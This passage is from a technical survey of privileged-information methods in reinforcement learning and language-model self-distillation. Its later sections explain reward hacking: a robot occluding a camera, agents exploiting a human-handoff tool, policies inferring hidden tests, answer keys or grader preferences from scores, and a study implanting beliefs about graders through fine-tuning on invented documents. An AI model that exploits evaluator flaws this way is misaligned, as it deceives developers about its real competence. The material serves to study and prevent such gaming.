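Baisero and Amato tested the critics on eight navigation tasks that require a policy to gather information or remember it. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, for instance, the policy gains a point at one exit and loses a point at the other, and it can learn which is which by first visiting a priest. The researchers ran each method 20 times per task.

| Tasks | State only | History only | History and state |
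|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two versions) | Failed | Failed | Learned the task |
| Shopping (two versions) | Slow, with a poor final policy | Worse or slower than with both | Best |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (two versions) | Failed | Learned the task | About the same as history only |
| Cleaner | Performance collapsed | Learned the task | About the same as history only |
| Car-Flag | Learned the task | Failed | About the same as state only |

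The critic with both inputs did best or tied for best on every task, but the researchers chose these tasks because they involve a lot of hidden information. The choice of critic made no significant difference on most of the popular multi-agent benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues tried, and they point out that these benchmarks often hide very little from the policy.

Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, gave the critic the state and the policy's compressed memory instead of the full history. In a simulated chase between two quadcopters, this critic learned faster than one given the state and the full history. Its advantage over a state-only critic was slight and appeared in an arena with walls, where the policy's history contained information that the state didn't.

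The history should matter most in information-gathering tasks. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) trains real robots to look around before they act, using extra sensors available only during training. In line with the theory, its critic receives both the privileged information and the policy's memory.

### Why the state helps at all

A perfect critic that sees only the history would already give the correct average update, so it isn't obvious why adding the state should help. In theory, it can even make training noisier. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a barista who serves tea without knowing whether the customer prefers tea or coffee. The right drink earns 1 and the wrong one −1. A critic that sees only the history predicts 0, while one that also sees the customer's preference predicts 1 or −1. The average update is the same with both critics,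 but the updates vary more with the second.

Seeing the state helps because critics in practice struggle to work out what a long history implies about the world. Baisero and Amato argue that, in theory, a random state drawn from the policy's belief would work just as well. Developers use the true state because the simulator already provides it.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) identifies an error, caused by *aliasing*, that giving the critic the state removes. A policy can't store an ever-growing history, so it keeps a limited memory, such as its last few observations. Aliasing occurs when different histories leave the same memory but support different beliefs about the state. A critic that has only this memory can't distinguish between those histories.

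The paper derives an upper limit on the critic's error after K training updates. For both kinds of critic, one part of the limit shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. Two other parts reflect the simplicity of the critic and a mismatch between the situations it learns from and those it predicts. For the critic without the state, there is also an aliasing term:

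2/(1 − γ) × the discounted total gap between the memory's belief and the full history's belief.

More training doesn't reduce the aliasing term if the memory stays the same. Suppose γ is 0.9, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the critic looks one step ahead. If the two beliefs always differ by 1%, the aliasing term is 2, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 10. The term disappears when the critic has both the state and the memory, because together they contain everything needed to predict what happens next.

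Giving the critic the state can also increase a different error, which measures how far the policy's update falls short of matching the critic's predictions. The analysis covers only simple linear critics and a fixed rule for updating the memory, so it explains why the state can help but doesn't predict how much a large neural network would gain.

### Where the plain method is inefficient

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that an unbiased critic doesn't guarantee efficient training. They study tasks with reasonably informative observations, meaning that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations. Even in these tasks, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, the number of attempts the plain method needs grows faster than any fixed power of the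 problem's size.

The plain method does only a small, fixed amount of computation for each step it observes. Finding a good policy takes a huge amount of computation, so the method has to collect a huge number of attempts.

Their alternative does more computation with each batch of data. It uses the simulator's states to learn how likely each state is, given the policy's recent observations and actions. It then updates the policy for every possible short memory, including those that didn't occur in the latest attempts, and averages the critic's predictions over the likely states. The number of attempts needed now grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, although the computing time still grows faster than that.

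This method got more reward than the plain one in seven of eight sets of small test problems with two or three hidden states. The largest gain was from 6.41 to 7.10. The researchers haven't yet scaled the method up to problems such as controlling a robot from images.

### Choosing what to show the critic

Developers often can't give the critic the full state, but Ebi and colleagues prove that they don't need to. As long as the critic also has the history, giving it any signal that depends on the state leaves the average update unchanged. The signal could be a reading from one extra sensor, or the action an expert with full information would take.

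Some signals are much more useful than others, so the paper proposes two tests of a signal's usefulness. In the first, before training, a developer runs a random policy and predicts the signal and the future reward from the history and the latest action. If the errors in the two predictions are related, the signal contains information about future reward that the history lacks. The second test trains critics with and without the signal and compares their predictions.

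These tests used an artificial task whose state had five features. The policy observed features 1 and 2, while the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. The table shows the total reward policies earned in tests throughout training, averaged over ten runs.

| What the critic had besides the history | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 106,000 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 107,000 |
| Features 1, 2 and 3 | 108,000 |
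| Features 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 123,000 |
| All five features | 119,000 |

Both tests favoured the combination that worked best. But results typically varied by 16,000 to 18,000 between runs, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

On 12 benchmark tasks, well-chosen signals often worked as well as the full state or better. In a card-matching game, the critic with the full state learned poorly, probably because much of the state was irrelevant. For six of the tasks, the researchers reported only the best signal they tried, which biases the results in the method's favor.

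Privileged evidence can also make up for a critic's smaller size. *Privy to the Foil* reports tests on two language models in which the critic was smaller than the policy but had privileged evidence. These critics scored 0.655 and 0.632 on a measure of how well they predicted results, compared with 0.446 and 0.564 for full-sized critics without the evidence. The policies trained with the smaller critics were also more accurate than those from the best competing method.

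### Why a better critic can't stop reward hacking

Ebi and colleagues' proof implies that giving the critic a privileged signal doesn't change the training objective, so if a hack is the best way to earn the reward, it remains the best way.

Suppose a robot earns a point whenever a camera image appears to show a block at its target. Moving the block to the target earns the point 60% of the time, while the trick of holding it between the camera and the target earns it 95% of the time. A critic with the block's exact coordinates can distinguish the two. But it learns to predict the reward, so it predicts 0.60 for moving the block to the target and 0.95 for the trick, and training favours the trick.

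The thruster experiment shows that a privileged critic can determine whether a policy learns a skill in a limited amount of training. Such a critic could also help a policy learn a hack that it would otherwise have missed. A biased critic can change which policy the training favours, but not reliably for the better. In the tiger problem, a biased critic discouraged the policy from gathering information even though the reward was correct.

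To stop a policy from earning reward by blocking the camera's view, the developer has to use the block's true coordinates in the score. Pinto and colleagues did this and also gave the state to the critic. Their simulator gave a reward only when the block's true position was close enough to the target.

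## Teachers that know more than the student, in robots and language models

A teacher with privileged information can demonstrate good behaviour, which a policy trained with a privileged critic has to find by trial and error. In robotics, developers first train a teacher that has the simulator's full state, then train a student to imitate it using only the sensors the real robot will have. Language model researchers took up a similar method in early 2026, in which the teacher sees a worked solution instead of the simulator's state.

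The student must eventually act without the teacher's information, so its performance depends heavily on whether it can infer that information for itself. Training has succeeded if it can, whereas an evaluator loses its advantage if the policy infers its hidden tests.

### Learning to drive from a teacher that cheats

*Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) applied this two-stage method to a simulated car. The teacher received a map of the area around the car that showed the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The student instead received the image from one forward-facing camera. Both also received the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". Each produced a series of points for the car to drive through, which a simple controller converted into steering, throttle and braking.

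The teacher learned by copying about four hours of driving by an autopilot that used the simulator's internal state. The student then learned to minimise the average of

‖T(f(image, speed)) − f*(map, speed)‖₁,

where f is the student and f* the teacher. T converts points in the camera's view into points on the map, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the differences between the two sets of points.

Chen and colleagues explain that two rounds of imitation work better than one because a camera student copying the autopilot directly would have to learn to see and to drive at the same time. The teacher is given a map of the scene, so it only has to learn to drive. The researchers could also rotate and shift this map to create situations missing from the recordings, such as a car pointing at the pavement.

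The student can then concentrate on learning to see, and the teacher gives it much more help than a recording would. A recording covers only the places the autopilot went, while the teacher can produce the right points for any situation, including those the student gets into through its own mistakes, and for every possible command at once.

The student completed every task in the original benchmark for the CARLA simulator, which no earlier system had done. That benchmark did not count collisions or run red lights, so a harder one called NoCrash is more informative. The student's success rate in dense traffic on NoCrash was 18 percentage points above the previous best.

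The student could follow the teacher because a camera picture shows most of what the map contains. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) conclude from cases like this one that, as a general rule, privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it.

Some hidden quantities can't be determined from a single observation but can be inferred from several. A walking robot may have no sensor for how slippery the ground is, but it can infer this from how its feet have just moved. Robert and Qader describe Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method for legged robots in which the student learns to reconstruct the privileged information from its own recent history, so it can still behave like the teacher.

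### The imitation gap

Imitation fails when the student can't recover what the teacher knew. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) work out what the student learns instead.

Let s be the full state, which the teacher sees, and o the student's observation. The teacher chooses action a with probability π_T(a | s), and the student with probability π(a | o). Imitation learning usually minimises the cross-entropy between the two, averaged over all the states that could lie behind the observation:

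−E[ Σ π_T(a | s) log π(a | o) | o ] = −Σ π̄(a) log π(a | o),

where the sums run over actions and π̄(a) = E[π_T(a | s) | o] is the teacher's average choice given what the student sees. The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between π̄ and the student's policy, and it is smallest when the two are equal. The best possible imitator therefore plays the average of the teacher's choices over everything it can't see.

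Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The teacher sees the prize and always wins 1. The student can't see it, so it copies the teacher's average behavior, opening each door half the time and winning 0.5 on average. Now suppose the student could look behind a door first, at a penalty of 0.1. Looking would raise its average reward to 0.9, but the teacher never needs to look, so the student doesn't learn to look no matter how many demonstrations it gets.

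Averaging the teacher's actions can lower the student's win rate even when the student has no way to check where the prize is. If the prize is behind the left door 70% of the time, the imitator opens the left door 70% of the time and wins 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A student that always opened the left door would win 70% of the time.

Over many steps, the loss can grow much larger. Weihs and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a goal at one end, where the student starts in the middle and can see only a short way. Suppose each end is ten steps away and the student sees one step ahead. A sensible student walks toward one end and turns back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, going left half the time and right half the time. A student that imitates the teacher therefore wanders at random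 until it can see one of the ends, and takes about 91 steps on average.

### Closing the gap

A common remedy is to imitate first and then continue with reinforcement learning, but the imitation stage can leave the student worse off than skipping it would. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, a student faces four doors. The first is worth 1 but needs a code, which the student has to learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one is worth 2 and two are worth −2, and only the teacher knows which one is worth 2. The teacher always opens that door, so the student learns to pick one of the three at random and averages −0.67. It never tries the first door, which is the best choice without the teacher's information. During reinforcement learning, the student then has to unlearn its random choice and find the code by chance.

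Weihs and colleagues propose deciding, situation by situation, whether to imitate. Their method, ADVISOR, minimises

w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss),

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the situation. To set w, they train an auxiliary policy that does nothing but imitate the teacher from the student's observations. Where it reproduces the teacher's action confidently, the student evidently has the information it needs, and w is close to 1. Where it can't, w is close to 0 and the reward takes over. In the two-door problem, the auxiliary policy would remain split between the doors while the teacher was certain, so the student would learn from reward and could discover that looking pays. Across thirteen tasks, ADVISOR did better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone and fixed combinations of the two.

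Another option is to drop the teacher and give its information to a critic, as *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* does. The robots learned from reward, so they could discover useful behaviour, such as looking around, that a fully informed teacher would never show.

Cai and colleagues ask when copying the teacher is enough. They first prove that it can fail even with unlimited data, using a task with one decision, two states, two observations and two actions. The imitator's loss can get arbitrarily close to (1 − γ)/4, where γ measures how much an observation reveals about the state, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and the largest possible reward is 1. When γ is 0.2, for example, the loss can approach 0.2.

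Cai and colleagues then give a sufficient condition, called the *deterministic filter condition*. The first observation must determine the first state, and after that, the previous state, the latest action and the new observation must together determine the current state. A student in such a task can track the state exactly and do whatever the teacher would do there. They prove that the student can learn this with data and computation that grow polynomially with the problem's size.

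The guarantee weakens only slightly if the student occasionally loses track of the state. If this happens in at most a fraction ε of attempts, and each attempt lasts H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the student earns at most Hε less than the teacher. For 100 steps and ε = 0.001, that is 0.1 out of a possible 100.

The two-door problem violates the condition because the student's first observation doesn't show where the prize is. A student trained to drive satisfies it only roughly, because a lorry can hide a pedestrian who appears on the teacher's map.

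### One language model in both roles

With language models, the same network can be both teacher and student. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a model this way and calls the method *on-policy self-distillation*. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself.

The student's prompt contains a mathematics problem. The teacher's prompt contains the same problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem using its own approach. The student writes up to 1,024 tokens. The teacher writes nothing, but at each position it computes how probable it would make every possible next token, given the student's text so far. Training minimises the average over problems x, reference solutions y* and student answers y of

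(1/|y|) Σₙ KL( p_T(· | x, y*, y₍<ₙ₎) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₍<ₙ₎) ),

where |y| is the length of the answer, y₍<ₙ₎ is its text before position n, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The teacher stays fixed as a copy of the original model, and only the student changes.

Suppose the problem asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5, and the student has just written "f′(x) =". It gives "6" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.7, while the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at this position is

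0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79,

and the update makes "6" more likely and "3" less likely. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest divergences usually came from words of style, such as connectives, rather than from the mathematics. They therefore capped how much any one token in the vocabulary could contribute.

This feedback is far more detailed than GRPO's, which gives every token in an answer the same credit. The teacher gives feedback on each token of a single answer, correct or not, so the student can learn even from problems where all the answers sampled for GRPO would earn the same reward.

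The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | Original | Best GRPO checkpoint | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

Self-distillation clearly helped the smallest model. For the two larger models, it beat GRPO only when the researchers chose the best checkpoint for each competition after seeing the results.

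### Losses in models that reason at length

Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first, which is called thinking mode. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, the student answered directly during training while the teacher used thinking mode. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) had the student use thinking mode during training too, and all five models they trained on mathematics got worse.

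| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

The students trained on answers of at most 4,096 tokens but could write up to 38,912 in the test, so they might have lost the ability to reason at length. Kaur and colleagues checked this by giving Qwen3-1.7B a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, with the same limit on training answers. This teacher raised the student's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2% without the solution in its prompt but lowered it to 35.0% with the solution, so the privileged information caused the drop.

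The teacher, a model with the solution in its prompt, wrote much shorter answers and still solved at least as many problems. The student learned to write shorter answers more reliably than it learned to match the teacher's accuracy. With a limit of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the trained students did as well as the original models or better, but they lost the benefit the originals got from reasoning for longer.

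This resembles the two-door problem, except that the student there couldn't observe the prize's position, whereas the statement of a mathematics problem determines its answer. The student still has to work that answer out. A teacher with the solution can skip this work, just as the teacher in the two-door problem can skip looking.

Kaur and colleagues found signs of this in individual tokens. A reasoning model often expresses doubt about a step by writing "wait" or "maybe", then tries something else. Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.2. If a teacher without the solution gives it 0.3, the signal is log(0.3/0.2) = +0.41, and training encourages the word. If a teacher with the solution gives it 0.05, the signal is log(0.05/0.2) = −1.39, and training discourages it. In the experiments, giving the teacher the solution changed the sign in this way, and the trained students wrote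 fewer words of doubt and correction even after the researchers adjusted for the shorter answers.

The solution also left fewer points where the reasoning could branch. Kaur and colleagues counted a position as a *fork* if the teacher gave no token a probability above 0.25. In the thinking model, a full solution reduced the median share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. In a model trained to answer directly, the share stayed near 6%, which may explain why self-distillation harms such models less.

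Two later studies cast doubt on whether this is the full explanation. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that switching the student to thinking mode during training turned gains into losses, both in Qwen3-1.7B and in SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. But in Qwen, the informed teacher discouraged words of reconsideration in both modes, including the one where training helped. When the researchers weakened the training signal on those words, the student used them about as often as before.

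Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) also trained thinking students with thinking teachers in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. Average accuracy across three Qwen3 models fell from 53.5% to 50.7% while their answers became 18% longer, so a student can evidently get worse without shortening its reasoning.

### How much the solution contributes

In the successful experiments, the teacher had the solution and was also in thinking mode, so either advantage could explain the gains. Li and colleagues separated the two by taking the solution away. Most of the gain came from the teacher's thinking mode. When the student answered directly in training and the teacher used thinking mode, the student's accuracy in thinking mode rose from 53.5% to 56.2% if the teacher had the solution and to 55.4% if it didn't.

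Zhang and colleagues got much the same result for Qwen3-1.7B on problems like those in its training data. Training without a solution raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while training with a polished solution, the best of six kinds of privileged information, raised it by 3.1. The 1.3-point difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing six kinds. In SmolLM3-3B, a complete reasoning trace added 2.0 points over training without a solution at step 50, but by step 100 all the trained versions were less accurate than the original model.

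In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained and tested Qwen3-8B as a student that answers directly, and sometimes gave the teacher the solution to a different problem.

| Teacher | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.6% |
| Answers directly, has the correct solution | 59.5% |
| Answers directly, has the solution to another problem | 67.6% |
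| In thinking mode, has the correct solution | 59.4% |
| In thinking mode, has no solution | 60.3% |

The training settings differed between the two kinds of teacher, so only comparisons within each pair are fair. In both pairs, the correct solution did worse than its alternative.

The student can't learn anything about a problem from an unrelated solution. Shrestha and Tessier suggest that the training may instead have recovered an ability the model already had. Qwen3-8B reasons very well in thinking mode, and the student's predictions moved more towards those of the original model in thinking mode than in the direction the solution would push them. Shrestha and Tessier caution that teachers given other problems produced much of the same similarity, so this doesn't prove where the gains came from. Zhao and colleagues' results for the small model therefore don't show that it learned from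 the solutions.

### Full solutions, bare answers and hints

The form of the solution may still matter, even if its content matters so little. Researchers have compared full solutions with bare answers several times, with conflicting results. Kaur and colleagues found that a bare answer did less damage than a full solution. Li and colleagues found the opposite. The table shows their changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five models, for two limits on the length of the student's training answers.

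| What the teacher has | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to another problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Two of Li and colleagues' five models were trained to answer directly, while all of Kaur and colleagues' were reasoning models. The two groups also used different loss functions, so the disagreement has several possible explanations, and no experiment has established which is correct.

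Li and colleagues also changed the answers they gave the teacher. On problems with whole-number answers, giving the teacher the correct number raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 34.0% to 39.9%. Using a fixed rule to replace each correct number with a wrong one raised the score to 42.2%. Having an answer seems to have changed how the teacher scored the text more than what the answer was.

In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers hints that leave out both the answer and the steps. One kind names a method or theorem, another describes how to think about the problem, and the third gives only its category. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, giving the teacher only the answer came within 0.2 points of giving it the full solution, and the best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 and 1.6 points. For the smallest model, the full solution worked best.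 The hints averaged between 18 and 39 tokens, compared with 657 for a solution. Teachers with full solutions disagreed most with the students before training, so strong disagreement isn't a sign of useful teaching.

Differences of this size are hard to trust. Robert and Qader note that a typical competition has only thirty questions, so each is worth more than three points in a single attempt, and scores can vary by up to fifteen points between random seeds. Averaging over many attempts reduces this noise but doesn't add questions. They also point out that even random training signals can improve Qwen models, though not Llama or OLMo models. Most of the evidence on self-distillation comes from Qwen models.

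The teacher's extra text also affects how much the student reasons. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports that leaving the model's own reasoning in the teacher's prompt let the student's reasoning grow longer during training and gave the best accuracy. Removing it drove the length of the student's reasoning towards zero, and replacing the model's attempt with an expert's solution strengthened the effect. A teacher prompted with a short, tidy solution may favor similar text, which the student then learns to produce.

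The same mechanism could teach a student to mention a solution it was never given. Averaging over problems removes what is specific to one solution but keeps any habit the teacher shows with all of them. If the teacher tended to refer to "the reference solution", the student would become more likely to use that phrase too. Asking the teacher to use its own approach, as Zhao and colleagues did, may reduce this habit.

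### Teachers closer to the student

A teacher's advice should be easier to follow if it builds on what the student can already do. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) takes the privileged information from the student's own answers. For each group of answers that GRPO samples, the method puts the shortest correct one in the teacher's prompt and has the teacher score the opening of the longest wrong one. The student therefore gets guidance where it started to go wrong, based on a solution it found itself.

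They add this loss to GRPO's, with a weight proportional to 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. The weight is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all or none are. Qwen3-8B reached 65.6% on three competitions, 1.6 points above GRPO and 0.8 above self-distillation with reference solutions. For the smaller models, reference solutions worked better overall, probably because those models' own correct answers are less reliable guides.

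Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copies the correct steps of the student's attempt word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones in the student's style. Giving the teacher this corrected attempt beat giving it the reference solution by 5.3 points. The reference solution changes the teacher's probabilities throughout the answer, including where the student was right, while the corrected attempt changes them mainly at the mistakes.

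Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, train the teacher itself to stay close to the student. They work with agents that use tools, and their privileged information comes from a stronger model's successful attempts. Companies often hide their best models' reasoning but reveal the actions, so the teacher gets only the list of tool calls or a hint based on it. Teacher and student share the same parameters and train together. The teacher maximises

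average reward − β × KL(teacher ‖ student),

so it pays a penalty for any step that the student would find unlikely. At the two doors, a large enough β would make it costly for the teacher to walk straight to the prize.

On customer service and travel planning tasks, this method beat the usual approach of training on a stronger model's outputs and then applying reinforcement learning, even when those outputs included the stronger model's full reasoning. Penaloza and colleagues also tested ordinary self-distillation plus a reward, which did equally well in some cases. As in ADVISOR, the reward can move the student away from the teacher's behavior when imitation doesn't work.

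It also brings back the evaluator's weaknesses. The customer service agents had a tool for passing the customer to a human, but the researchers removed it because it consistently led to reward hacking. In the travel task, the researchers rewrote the original scoring rules because they led policies to settle on undesired behaviour. The teacher had examples of a stronger model doing the job properly, but both it and the student were still trained to maximise the reward.

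## How the policy learns what was hidden from it

Reinforcement learning favours anything that raises the score, including knowledge of how the evaluator assigns it. A policy can get this knowledge from the scores themselves, from text about how developers grade models, or from files it can access.

### What the hidden material is worth

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a precise test for whether an agent would benefit from knowing something. They draw a decision as a graph in which arrows show what influences what, and arrows into the decision show what the agent observes. A variable X has *value of information* if

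best average reward when the agent observes X > best average reward when it doesn't.

Suppose a policy gets a reward of 1 for each problem it solves and solves 60% of them unaided. With the answer key it would get 1 every time, which would raise its average reward by 0.4 per problem. If the policy already solved 95% of the problems, the key would add only 0.05. The incentive to find the key is therefore strongest on hard problems.

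The graph can sometimes show that a variable X has no value to the agent, because X adds no information about the reward once we know the agent's decision and its other observations. In the paper's example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's school affects their grades through the quality of teaching, but in this hypothetical group gender has no effect. The program can therefore gain from knowing the school but not the gender.

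Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the graph alone can do better, because whenever the graph leaves X connected to the reward, X is valuable in at least some problems with that graph. Hidden tests are connected to the reward because the developer added them to change which answers score well.

The definition covers only things the agent's decision can't affect, such as a fixed answer key. A user's later rating depends on what the policy does, so the policy may also gain by influencing it, which the paper treats as a separate incentive.

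The theorem is about the best possible policy, and a trained policy may fall well short of it. But if a behaviour happens to reveal or use the hidden material and the score rises, training reinforces that behaviour, even if the policy has no goal of learning the material.

### Learning the task or learning the mistakes

Some of this learning is what the developer wants. Suppose the hidden tests for a sorting function include an empty list. A policy that learns to handle empty lists has learned part of the task. But if the policy learns that the tests never use more than 100 items, and writes a function that fails on longer lists, it has learned to rely on a flaw in the evaluator.

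We can write the score as

score = true value + evaluator's error.

Knowledge that helps the policy predict the true value can improve its work as well as its score, but only the score improves if the knowledge just helps it predict the error.

A memorised answer key is a less obvious case because the answers are correct. The evaluator's mistake is to reward recall as much as reasoning. The developer rewards correct answers to teach the policy to solve problems, and a policy that recalls the answers hasn't learned to solve new problems.

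### How much a score can reveal

Information theory limits how fast a policy can learn hidden material from its scores. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It carries less when the result is predictable, averaging about 0.47 bits if the policy passes 90% of the time and about 0.08 bits if it passes 99% of the time.

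A rubric can reveal more. Suppose a judge marks eight criteria as met or not met. If the criteria have equal weights, the reward can take only nine values. If the weights differ enough that every combination gives a different total, it can take 256 values and so reveal up to eight bits.

| Reward | Most it can reveal per attempt | Most it can reveal in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 1 million bits |
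| Eight criteria with equal weights | 3.2 bits | 3.2 million bits |
| Eight criteria, every combination distinguishable | 8 bits | 8 million bits |

An answer key with 10,000 items of 10 bits each contains 100,000 bits. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, but a million attempts could in principle carry ten times as much information as the key contains, so the one-bit limit does not protect the key in a long training run.

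Shorter runs can also supply more bits than this key contains. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, applies the same limit of one bit per answer to a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each, which could supply up to 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers could supply up to 5.3 million bits. Self-distillation isn't subject to this limit, because a teacher that has the solution gives feedback on every token.

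### Why bits don't measure what the policy learns

A policy that guesses answers would memorise the key much more slowly than the limit allows. A 10-bit item has 1,024 equally likely answers, so a first guess is almost certain to be wrong and its result carries only about 0.01 bits. A policy that never repeated a guess would need about 512 attempts per item on average. A million attempts allow 100 guesses for each of the 10,000 items, which would uncover about a tenth of the key.

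A model told the right value can learn it in one step, while a model told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of attempts proportional to the number of possible values. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 training runs that fit this pattern.

Guessing is faster when the policy already produces the right answer some of the time. If it does so one time in ten, a group of 16 samples will usually contain the right answer, and GRPO will make that answer more likely. Detailed scores also speed up guessing. If eight yes-or-no facts each have a distinguishable weight, the score for a single attempt shows which ones the policy got wrong, and the policy could correct them all on the next attempt.

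The limit can also make scores look safer than they are. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses why reinforcement learning works so well on language models even though it seems to supply little information. One common explanation is that it mainly brings out behaviour the model could already produce. Thinking Machines found that, on mathematics problems, training an add-on with about 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters, which is consistent with a small but effective change.

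A policy can therefore learn to exploit an evaluator from very few bits of information. If it knows 1,024 ways to fool a program, it needs only 10 bits to identify the one that works, and it can then use that trick on every problem. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, a policy that learned that only the last two digits counted could ignore the other ten.

Whether information recurs during training matters more than the total number of bits. If each problem appears only once, its answer is useless to the policy afterwards. But a judge that gives credit for vague remarks will probably do so on new problems too. Using fresh problems therefore protects the answer key but doesn't stop the policy from learning how the evaluator tends to grade.

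### Scores that give away a test set

Machine learning competitions had this problem before language models did. Participants submit predicted labels for test examples whose correct labels are hidden, get a score, and can use it to adjust their next submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies how far public leaderboard scores can drift from participants' true ability.

A participant can exploit the scores without looking at the examples. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no labels. A random list of labels will score close to 50%. If it scores 50.4%, it agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than not. If it scores 49.6%, reversing every label raises the score to 50.4%.

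The participant collects 1,000 such lists and sets each label by majority vote among them. The resulting list would score about 60% on the leaderboard but still only 50% on new examples. With 100 lists, the leaderboard score would be about 53%. The false improvement grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions, the same rate Blum and Hardt give for the error of an ordinary leaderboard.

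GRPO does something similar when it reinforces above-average answers, without anyone having to design the attack. SpecBench's hidden tests avoided this problem because the agents never received a score from them.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the margin is 5 percentage points, a participant's published score can improve only about 20 times. By the paper's counting argument, 1,000 submissions would reveal at most about 360 bits. An ordinary leaderboard with exact scores could reveal up to 13 bits per submission, or about 13,000 in all.

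As a result, the Ladder's error bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions. A thousandfold increase in submissions raises the bound by about 26%, whereas the square root of the number of submissions grows 32-fold. The guarantee is weaker when a participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed to keep the error within a given limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

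The Ladder suits competitions because the organiser only needs an accurate score for the best submission. Reinforcement learning compares answers of every quality, so withholding most scores would remove most of the training signal.

### Beliefs about the grader

A policy may also have read about graders before its training begins, since many papers describe how developers score their models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards.

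Normally, a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave alike, because the grader usually rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers separated the two by making copies of a model and teaching them opposite beliefs. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

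rate of the first style when the grader prefers it − rate when the users prefer it.

A model that follows the grader has a positive difference, and one that follows users has a negative difference.

The researchers taught the model each belief by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

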